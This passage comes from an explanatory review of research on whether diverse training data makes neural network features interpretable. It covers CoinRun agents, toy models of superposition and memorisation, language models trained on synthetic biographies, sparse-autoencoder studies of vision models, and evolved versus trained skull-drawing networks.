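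This procedure selects features that matter to the value function, so it reveals little about the rest of the layer. Labels based on the most extreme examples can also mislead. One feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby, even though all of its top examples contain buzzsaws.

To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited features out of the network. For a feature with direction *v*, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

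*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²,

which removes whatever lies along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If *v* lies along one channel, this simply disconnects that channel. This is the edit that made the agent lose so many more levels to buzzsaws. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

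The edits therefore had roughly the effects expected from the labels. But they only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws, and repeated editing could not raise the blindness above about 50% without damaging the network's other abilities.

The other layers were harder to interpret. Early-layer features seemed mostly to be memorised arrangements of colours, while later-layer features seemed to respond to obscure mixtures of objects. Hilton and colleagues connected this to what the generator varies. It rearranges objects, but the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, so training was diverse only at the level of objects. The match is suggestive, but it inspired the hypothesis, so it isn't an independent test of it. The architecture also mattered, since using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object features in one layer, rather than spreading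 them over several and mixing them with less interpretable ones.

### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

Hilton and colleagues then varied the number of training levels, training two agents for each of seven level counts. Two researchers independently rated eight features per agent without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. A good feature had to focus consistently on the same kind of object, and its contribution to the value function had to make sense.

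| Training levels | Success on unseen levels (mean of two agents) | Features judged interpretable (mean of four ratings) | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents, including those trained on few levels, completed more than 99% of their training levels. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. The features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects.

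The ratings are noisy, but the trend is too large to dismiss as noise. Every rating for 10,000 or more levels is higher than every rating for 3,000 or fewer, with one exception. The exception is an outlying rating for an agent trained on 100 levels, and it is still lower than every rating in the bottom three rows.

However, interpretability and generalisation did not always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, while the average rating fell slightly. Between 3,000 and 10,000, success rose by only 7 points, but the average rating almost doubled. Perhaps an agent can improve at first by memorising more situations, and needs general object detectors only to eliminate most of its remaining failures. This is only a guess, because the experiment tested just seven level counts and the ratings varied so much.

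Hilton and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the experiment. The raters could sometimes infer roughly how many levels an agent had trained on, for instance from how smoothly its value estimate rose. The raters also stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate it. The researchers call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Another problem is that the ratings partly measure whether a network has generalised, so some correlation between interpretability and generalisation is inevitable. Raters marked a feature down if it relied on background objects, because these should not affect the agent's chance of success. But memorising a level often means relying on its background. A feature that responds to one patch of scenery near the end of level 37 might be easy to describe and predict, yet it would score badly.

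Increasing a different kind of diversity also failed to help. Hilton and colleagues generated synthetic images to activate chosen features strongly. This method gives recognisable pictures for networks trained on photographs, but for CoinRun it gave featureless clouds of colour. They retrained the network with randomly generated sprites, added noise to the frames and briefly tried adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to fool it. None of this noticeably improved the images. They suspect that the network could still win by recognising small clusters of pixels, so the extra variety did not require it to learn more. On this view, diversity helps only if it makes such shortcuts fail, which significantly qualifies the original hypothesis.

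### A possible mechanism in toy networks

A toy network studied in Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, shows how the amount of training data could determine which features form. Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, which play the role of features. Each number is zero with probability 0.999, so an average example has ten active features. The network compresses the list *x* into two numbers and tries to rebuild it:

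*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features, so the network has to choose what to store.

With a small training set, the network stores the examples themselves. It represents five examples as the corners of a pentagon in the two-dimensional space, and more examples as a polygon with more corners. The directions for the 10,000 features look disordered. With a large training set, the network instead represents five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. Henighan and colleagues call the first case "data point features" and the second "generalizing features". A network trained on the small set would seem uninterpretable to anyone looking for general features, although its structure is simple.

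They quantified the change by calculating how much of a dimension each stored item has to itself. For an example with compressed vector *hᵢ*, this is

*D*ᵢ = ‖*hᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ(*ĥᵢ*·*hⱼ*)²,

where *ĥᵢ* is *hᵢ* scaled to length 1 and the sum covers all the examples. *T* examples spaced evenly around a circle get 2/*T* each. As the training set grows, this number shrinks for the examples, and for a few features it eventually jumps. Error on new examples gets worse before the jump and then improves, a pattern known as double descent.

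The paper includes two replications by outside researchers. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but general features appeared at 20,000 examples in his networks, compared with 5,000 in the original. When Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as common, the transition occurred with training sets a tenth the size.

Jermyn also found that changing how often features occurred moved the transition point. Across networks with very different feature frequencies, general features appeared once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times, though Jermyn cautioned that the pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions. This fits the idea that a network has to see a feature in several combinations before it can separate the feature from whatever accompanies it. Strengthening the training penalty on large weights did not move the transition,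 although it should have brought it earlier if that penalty were what made the network run out of room for examples.

The transition at ten appearances may also depend more on how the networks were trained than on which solution best fits the data. In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* (2023), Henighan, Jermyn and Olah tried a range of learning rates on the same toy problem. Memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, by which point each feature has appeared about 500 times. The confusing behaviour at intermediate dataset sizes came from poor optimisation, and better-trained networks in this range memorised clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. The researchers expect such optimisation failures to be less common in realistic networks, which have more dimensions. Still, general features can form even when memorising would fit the training data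 better, so the amount of data alone doesn't determine the transition point.

The size of the network can also matter. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained small language-model-style networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They build on an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which memorisation and a general method for addition compete within a network. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Since training penalises large weights, it should produce the general method above some critical number of examples.

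Huang and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer examples to answer new sums almost perfectly. A network with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000, while one with a hidden size of 64 needed 3,000. The larger networks could also memorise more, but this extra capacity didn't make them rely on memorisation. Hilton and colleagues had speculated that big enough networks might form interpretable features even without diversity. This result makes that more plausible, but Huang and colleagues only measured accuracy on new sums and didn't examine features.

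Adding a task to the training mix can make generalisation harder if the new task rewards memorising. In one experiment that mixed addition with a pure memorisation task, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised on addition.

A CoinRun agent trained on few levels might store particular places, while one trained on many levels might store objects. But the toy experiments don't test whether people can understand general features, because Henighan and colleagues chose the features in advance and knew what to look for. A network trained on real data could learn features that are general but unfamiliar.

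### Is diversity or data volume responsible?

Henighan and colleagues varied the number of examples but always drew them from the same distribution. The CoinRun experiment has a similar limitation. An agent with 100 levels can replay them any number of times, so training on fewer levels doesn't mean training on fewer frames. But each new level adds new frames, new arrangements and better coverage of combinations at the same time. The experiment shows that repeating old levels is no substitute for adding new ones, but it can't show why new levels help.

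In one of his toy experiments, Jermyn repeated a single example five times in a training set of 30,000. The extra copies encouraged memorisation. The network gave the example its own direction, which displaced one of the five general features it would otherwise have stored.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated variety from repetition in a more realistic setting. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each stating six facts such as birthplace, university and employer. They varied the number of ways the biographies presented these facts but kept the facts the same. They trained language models on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

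With one biography per person, and the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person, each with its sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. A model more than five times as large, trained 1,350 times on each person's single biography, still could not use the facts to answer questions about new people.

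The variety also changed the models' internal representations. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from a model's activations partway through a biography. In models trained on single biographies, the probe for a person's employer scored about 2%, close to the 1.5% baseline, until just before the text named the employer. The models had apparently linked the employer to the preceding facts rather than to the person. In models trained on five shuffled biographies, probes for all six facts scored nearly 100% right after the person's name.

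Some kinds of variety helped much more than others. Five rewordings in a fixed order brought accuracy on the questions to 41%. Shuffling the same six sentences into five orders, without rewording them, brought it to 70%. But giving each person only one biography, in a random order, left it at 4.4%. A model seems to need several versions of the same person's facts, so that no single neighbouring fact always predicts the next one.

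This is the best evidence here that diversity can reorganise a network's representations when the underlying information stays the same. It doesn't show whether people can interpret what the network learns by itself, because the researchers chose the six facts in advance and their probes could make small adjustments to the model's input layer. Variety in the biographies also wasn't strictly necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people from the start of training, a model with one biography per person reached 86.6% accuracy on the other half. A supporter of the hypothesis could reasonably count those questions as another form of diversity.

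### Do general features make sense to people?

Evidence beyond CoinRun also links diverse training to generalisation, though the step from generalisation to interpretability is harder to defend. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), agents trained on between 1 and 10,000 levels of several multiplayer games. In every game, agents that trained on more levels did better on unseen ones, while their scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly.

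Vision models provide the most direct comparison. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* paired networks trained on about 1 million labelled photographs with networks of similar design trained on 400 million captioned images. People were no better at predicting what activates the units of the networks trained on more data. Across all nine networks, classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks were not more interpretable. GoogLeNet, the oldest, was at least as interpretable as the newest.

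*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) revealed a flaw in that study's method. It repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the images that strongly activate a unit with images that reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored 50% by guessing. They scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, probably because they could rule out the wrong answer without understanding the unit. When each network's original score is compared with its new baseline, the ranking of the two networks reverses. Small differences between the original scores are therefore not reliable evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

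Colin and colleagues designed a new test to avoid this problem. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models, then asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image or to describe the feature in words. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the larger of two models trained on labelled images scored 86, while four models of similar size with broader pretraining scored between 71 and 80. The descriptions gave a similar ranking. Models that performed better on standard vision tasks were not significantly more interpretable, and for image classification the correlation was negative (−0.48).

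With only six models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The models also differed in how they were trained, as well as in the breadth of their data. The two baselines learned from human-chosen category labels, which may have pushed their features towards human concepts, while the other four learned from captions or from images alone. Colin and colleagues also selected features by their importance for classifying photographs into such categories. Their best predictor of interpretability was whether a feature was active in a small region of the image rather than across much of it (a correlation of 0.91 with clicking scores). One of the four models trained on broader data used a method that explicitly encourages such local features, and it was among the most interpretable of the four.

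These results don't refute the diversity hypothesis in its original form. A million photographs may already be diverse enough that adding more would help little, just as CoinRun ratings stopped rising after 30,000 levels. But a plateau would not explain why the broadly trained models did worse. The results show at least that good performance on varied tasks doesn't guarantee interpretable features, and that the training objective can matter as much as the data.

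### Later work on CoinRun

No published study appears to have repeated the level-count experiment in CoinRun or any other game. The closest later test is in Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), and its results are mostly unfavourable to the hypothesis. Filan trained networks on about 900,000 CoinRun transitions, each a pair of consecutive frames, to predict whether the agent had just earned a reward. Reaching the coin earned 10, and everything else earned 0. The two main networks predicted rewards well on held-out data, with mean squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

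Filan expected such a network to represent the distance between the agent and the coin, and trained linear probes to look for it. On frames where the coin was in view, the best probe had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average distance. The networks therefore contained some information about distance, but not an accurate linear representation of it.

They did worse on edited frames. When Filan moved the coin so that the agent jumped up to meet it, the predicted reward fell from about 9.7 to 0.3 or less, although the agent still reached the coin. Frames of random noise often received predicted rewards close to or above 10.

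Filan's experiment differs from the original in important ways. The networks predicted rewards instead of playing the game, nobody rated their features, and the number of levels didn't vary. A probe for distance can also miss a feature that the network uses. The network might represent some unusual function of distance, as Filan notes, or detect contact between the agent and the coin. Still, networks that had trained on randomly generated levels and did well on held-out data lacked a clear version of a feature that a person would consider central to the task.

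A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the training data were not diverse in the relevant way. CoinRun always puts the coin at the end of the level, so an agent can learn to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin. Filan's networks may never have needed to recognise contact from an unusual direction. The reply is reasonable, but it shows how hard the hypothesis is to test. If researchers decide whether training was "diverse enough" only after seeing whether the features are interpretable, no result can count against the hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues left open how to measure diversity and how to predict the amount needed. For a decisive test, researchers would have to settle both before looking at the features.

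## The view that broad training leaves features mixed

Sceptics can accept that diverse training makes networks generalise better and still doubt that it makes their features more interpretable. They point to the limited capacity of each layer, to tests in which people tried to interpret broadly trained networks, and to the way gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches a solution.

### Why rare features overlap

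Suppose a network trains only on chess commentary, where one passage in 50 mentions a pinned knight. Adding 99 equally large collections on other subjects makes those mentions a hundred times rarer. The broader mixture has more features in total, but a single passage still contains only a few, so each feature is active less often.

These conditions produce superposition in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. The networks have the same design as those in Henighan and colleagues' memorisation experiments. They compress a list of feature values *x* into a few numbers and rebuild it as *x*′. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features matter more than others, so training minimises Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

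With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on *S*. If the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At *S* = 0.8 it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At *S* = 0.9 it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The smallest case, a network with one dimension for two equally important features, shows why. Each feature is active with probability *p*. The network could store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second, for an expected error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or it could store both as the single number *x*₁ − *x*₂, with positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second. This produces no error unless both are active at once, so the expected error is *p*²/3. If both features are always active,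 the error is 0.083 for dropping one and 0.333 for overlapping them. If each is active a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003.

The ReLU function is essential here. For a network without it, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ)²,

where *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The second always outweighs the first once the dimensions run out, so a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions. ReLU changes this because it removes negative readings, as with the three arrows at 120 degrees.

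Which features overlap depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never co-occur tend to point in opposite directions, while features that always co-occur tend to be at right angles. Broad data should contain many pairs that almost never co-occur, such as a pinned knight in chess and a cake tin in a recipe. A neuron that responds to both would look incoherent to a person but would rarely cause an error. The same tendency could make superposition less visible within one subject. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the features within each set stayed nearly at right angles.

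Rarity can also help separate features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair were always active together. When the pairs were active between a quarter and half of the time, the network merged each pair into a single direction. When they were active less than 5% of the time, each of the six features had its own direction, and the six directions formed a hexagon. The rarer features therefore shared dimensions, which makes individual neurons harder to interpret, but could be told apart by their directions.

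Elhage and colleagues set the rarity of each feature by hand, and they consider it very unclear how much of their results applies to real networks. They didn't test whether broadening a real dataset increases superposition, so the sceptics' claim that it does is an extrapolation.

### Overlap in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) presents evidence that large language models rely heavily on superposition. It also distinguishes two regimes in a similar toy network. Under weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its error comes from the features it drops. Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the error comes from overlaps between these directions.

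Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among *ν* directions in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap (the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions) is at least

√[(*ν* − *m*) / (*m*(*ν* − 1))],

which approaches 1/√*m* when there are many more directions than dimensions. The error depends on squared overlaps, so under strong superposition it should fall as 1/*m*. In the toy networks it did, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

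Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model uses a separate vector for each token (a word or word fragment) to score it as the possible next one. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as *m*^(−0.91), close to the predicted *m*^(−1). In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap would be about 1/64, and halving it would require a model four times as wide.

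This is good evidence that token vectors overlap, but it supports the sceptics' view less than it seems to. A model with only a few thousand dimensions can't give each of more than 50,000 tokens its own dimension, and even random vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/*m*. Developers also normally fix the vocabulary before training, so the result doesn't show that broader data increase the overlap. Finally, tokens differ from the abstract features, such as refusal, that interpretability researchers look for in a model's middle layers.

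The toy results also suggest that the data aren't the only influence on superposition. Liu and colleagues moved a network from weak to strong superposition just by changing how training penalised or encouraged large weights, whatever the feature frequencies.

Overlap does seem to help, however. At equal width, toy networks with stronger superposition had lower error. Overlap may also speed up training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a toy network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network that received 1,024 features of unequal frequency. Without overlap, the network learned common features first and rare ones much later. For one set of frequencies, the error in mid-training should fall as *t*^(−0.09), where *t* is training time, so halving the error would take about 2,000 times as much training time. When the researchers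 compressed the features into fewer dimensions, the network learned all of them in parallel and the error fell roughly as 1/*t*, so doubling the training time roughly halved it.

If real networks behave similarly, overlap would be especially useful for broad data with many rare features. But Chen and colleagues imposed the overlap through a fixed random projection, so they didn't show that training would produce it. The narrow layer also eventually limited the network's accuracy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers encourage superposition to get better performance from smaller models, which would probably make single neurons even harder to interpret.

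### Recovering overlapping features

Superposition makes neurons hard to read, but it doesn't necessarily destroy the features. According to the theory of compressed sensing, a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero. In the pentagon, a single active feature moves the network's two numbers towards one corner, which identifies the feature. Mistakes arise when several features are active. If the two neighbours of a corner are both active at strength 1, they produce the same two numbers as that corner's own feature at strength 0.62. Such coincidences become less common as features become rarer, so the rarity that encourages superposition also makes the features easier to recover, at least in principle.

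Some experiments support this reply. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared neurons with other directions in an early layer of an image classifier. They found the directions by grouping images that produced similar activations, then scored each neuron and direction by how alike its five most activating images were. These directions scored higher than both the neurons and those from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But the score is only a rough substitute for human judgement. The same image-similarity measure predicted people's choices in an earlier experiment moderately well for early layers and less well for later ones. The classifier was also trained on a small dataset with ten categories, so the result doesn't show what happens to directions as training becomes broader.

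SAEs have since become the usual tool for finding such directions. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they reveal interpretable features in vision models as well as language models. But researchers often judge vision SAEs by technical properties, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations, how few entries are active at once and how close to perpendicular the directions are. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether these properties indicate that people can understand the features.

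They scored features by adapting the automated method used for language models to images. A captioning model described each patch of an image, and a language model used these captions to explain a feature and predict its activity in other images. A user study supported the score as a measure of interpretability. The standard measures correlated neither with this score nor with one another. An SAE can therefore do well on the standard measures without producing features that people understand, so the claim that SAEs undo superposition needs direct tests of interpretability.

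### Testing single units

Sceptics can also cite measurements of how well people understand broadly trained networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* covered 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed quality checks. The researchers thought scale might improve interpretability, partly because a larger network has more units and so less need for superposition.

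Participants shown real photographs as examples picked the right image about 80% of the time for every network. The extra training images brought no improvement, and the newer ConvNeXt and ViT scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

The 80% accuracy also depends on the extreme contrast between the two images in each pair. The researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images for one network trained on about 1 million photographs and a counterpart trained on 400 million captioned images. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs.

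An important weakness of the comparison between 1 million and 400 million images is that the networks with less data learned to assign category labels, while those with more data learned to match images with captions. The broader data could have helped while the caption task hurt, or the reverse, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Interpretability also differed between layers, which the averages don't show. In both caption-trained networks, later layers were clearly more interpretable than early ones, while networks of the same design trained on labelled photographs showed this pattern much less. The researchers suggest that large-scale pretraining may improve later layers while making early ones worse. This would roughly fit the diversity hypothesis if web images vary more in subject matter than in edges and textures. But captions also describe subject matter, so training on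 captions might have produced the pattern even without broad data.

### Testing directions instead

The study also assumed that features line up with single units, as its authors acknowledge. If broad training increases superposition, the test could miss features that are readable as directions. Colin and colleagues describe two 2024 follow-ups that made this seem plausible. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test and found that networks differed mainly in how many extremely uninterpretable units they had, which the researchers linked to superposition. Colin and several co-authors found that tests of neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

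Colin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAE features, and the four broadly trained networks still scored below the labelled-image network of similar size. When several people described the same feature, the average similarity of their descriptions was 0.52 for the labelled-image network and between 0.43 and 0.46 for the others. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a network's features made sense. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, although it had the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement between descriptions.

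Differences in SAE quality don't seem to explain the gap. The SAEs for the two labelled-image networks had almost identical reconstruction accuracy, but the networks' scores on the clicking test differed by nearly six points. When the researchers counted only the features that reappeared after retraining the SAEs, no network's score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both labelled-image networks stayed ahead.

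Colin and colleagues suggest that broad pretraining may be responsible, since networks did poorly whether or not they were trained with captions. They speculate that these networks develop "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but mean little to people. Networks were more interpretable, though, when what they represented as similar more closely matched people's broad categories, with a correlation of 0.84 on the clicking test.

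The choice of images may have favoured the labelled-image networks, because the researchers trained every SAE on activations from the same 1.28 million labelled photographs. If a broadly trained network had clear features for diagrams, handwriting or satellite images, this procedure would probably have missed many of them. The study answers the objection that earlier work tested only neurons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. That would require networks with the same design and training task, trained on narrower and broader collections of the same size, and SAEs trained on activations from both collections.

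### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional training tends to produce disorganised representations even when the network performs perfectly. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, such as separate mechanisms for counting bricks and counting apples. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind the person.

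Their main experiment uses small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the full image. The researchers can also display each neuron's activity across all pixels as an image, which lets them see what that neuron contributes.

One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the software varied the underlying networks to produce the next generation, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The process had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers but random weights and trained it by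 gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

The neurons differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one particular weight widens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular, patchy patterns that become symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture without clear meaning. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, as did networks that used only ReLU functions.

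The trained network might contain the same features in directions that don't line up with its neurons, so Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation. They still found disorder. They also changed many weights at once in random combinations, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of neurons or directions. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained network's didn't.

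The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The evolved network started small and grew gradually, and people guided its development. Symmetry appeared in its ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything resembled a skull, so later features could build on it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm but made Picbreeder images its explicit targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

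### From one image to a large model

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull picture to everything a language model can do, because the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. But the skull network trains on the whole picture, so it can draw each half separately without penalty, while a language model constantly receives inputs that were not in its training data. The skull network also trains on only one skull, which is about as undiverse as training can be, so the diversity hypothesis would predict the disorder inside it.

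The evolved network is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. It has readable features without a diverse training set, which seems to contradict the "only if" half. A supporter could answer that the network's ancestors drew many different images, so its weights had to be useful for more than one picture. But this would stretch "training distribution" well beyond its usual meaning.

For language models, the evidence of fracturing is indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 (2020) added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 later got both right. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace specified numbers in a list but not specified words in a sentence. These examples fit the idea that a model uses different mechanisms for the same operation. But each rests on only a few trials, and replacing words, unlike replacing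 numbers, creates a conflict with grammar. A later model's success is also inconclusive, since it could have unified the mechanisms or fixed each one separately.

Studies of networks' internal workings are more informative. One team found that a network trained on Othello moves tracked the state of the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when particular squares were occupied, rather than with the general rules of the game. Researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. Kumar and colleagues count both as signs of fracturing. However, combining estimates can still be a single general method if the model does it whenever it adds, whatever the numbers describe.

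Fracturing would be a different problem from superposition, although Kumar and colleagues think fracturing may be an underlying cause of superposition. If a network has one counting feature that overlaps with others, an SAE could recover it. If the network counts bricks and apples separately, a perfect SAE would find two features. A researcher could understand both and still not realise that the network has no general ability to count.

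### Would broader data help?

Kumar and colleagues think enough examples might lead a network to unify its separate mechanisms, as GPT-4's success at adding animals may suggest, but that more examples might instead reduce errors while leaving the representation just as fractured. Even if broad data unified common concepts, they would expect fractures to persist where examples are scarce.

They also describe how breadth could make the problem worse. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus problems require some arithmetic before the model has learned a general method, so training may produce a makeshift method of arithmetic just for calculus, and could produce another for every other subject that involves numbers. On this account, the order of the material matters as well as its variety, and training on a broad mixture in random order could be especially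 likely to cause fracturing. The biography experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest otherwise, since training on several shuffled versions of each biography led models to link facts to the right person. But those versions all described the same facts, whereas arithmetic may take quite different forms in different subjects.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in terms close to identifiability theory. Two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention. The two skull networks are an extreme case because they produce the same value at every pixel, so training on more pixels from that picture could not favour one over the other. To favour the symmetric network, training would need new targets that are easier to draw with a shared, symmetric mechanism.

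Kumar and colleagues propose such an experiment for future work, in which one network learns to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually vast numbers, with an extra input that selects which one to draw. If symmetry began to appear in the early layers as the number of skulls grew, that would be direct evidence that diversity can organise a network's features. If the drawings improved but the neurons stayed disorganised, sceptics would have a clear case of diversity helping performance but not interpretability.

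## Which kind of diversity changes representations

We can't tell from the CoinRun level counts whether more images or more combinations improved the agent's features. Uselis and colleagues varied the two separately in image classifiers and found that new combinations of familiar properties mattered far more than additional images. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to reach a narrower conclusion, that the most extreme combinations matter most.

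### More images or more combinations

The classifier experiments use grids like the earlier one of colours and shapes. Each factor has *n* values, and each value appears in *k* training combinations. With ten digits, ten colours and *k* = 4, the network sees 40 of the 100 combinations, while other properties vary freely. Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from random weights to name both factors, then tested it on the missing combinations. They set up the test in the networks' favour, even choosing the version of each that did best on the test set, so failures are more informative than successes.

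When each factor had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, the networks named both factors almost perfectly in familiar combinations. On unseen combinations, accuracy at recognising digits dropped by around 78%, but in every dataset accuracy on at least one factor dropped by only 3% to 17%. Perhaps the networks learned the easier factor properly and partly guessed the harder one from it.

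To test the effect of data volume, the researchers reduced this to one combination per value and quadrupled the number of images. Accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen combinations. But the test was almost impossible to pass, because if every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, the digit label and the colour label always agree in training. A network that gives matching answers for a green 3 must get at least one of them wrong, however many red 3s it has seen.

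Other results from the same paper are a fairer test of whether more data could help. On MPI3D, a set of real photographs, more images brought no benefit even with two combinations per value. On coloured digits, increasing coverage from 40% to 80% of the combinations while keeping the training set at 60,000 images raised accuracy on the remaining combinations from 66.0% to 95.1%. A vision transformer, a different type of network, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. Doubling the number of images for a transformer trained on abstract shapes lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 57.3%.

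With *k* fixed, accuracy rose as the number of values grew, even though the share of combinations seen in training fell, so coverage isn't the whole explanation either. A network may be able to memorise a few pairings as separate objects, but this becomes less practical as the number of pairings grows.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports a similar benefit in language from a greater variety of expressions of the same grammatical type, such as verbs. The variety also increased "compound divergence", a measure of how differently the training and test sets combine the same parts. Accuracy rose too, although earlier researchers had proposed that this divergence is the core difficulty of generalising to new combinations.

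### How the representation changes

Uselis and colleagues also tested whether the networks' activations were linearly factored, meaning that the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. They estimated one vector per value and calculated how much of the variation in the activations sums of these vectors explained (*R*²). They also trained linear probes on all the combinations, including those the network hadn't been trained on.

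| Combinations seen in training | Accuracy of linear probes | Structure of the representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Below 80% | Factors entangled | Near chance |
| Middle range, up to about 75% | About 100% | Linear structure begins to form | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | About 100% | *R*² above 0.8, factors nearly at right angles | Above 90% on most datasets |

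The lower boundary is unclear because the paper gives both 10% and 25% as the start of the middle range. The first phase also overlaps with the impossible test described above. One dataset has 14 values per factor, so coverage below 10% means one combination per value.

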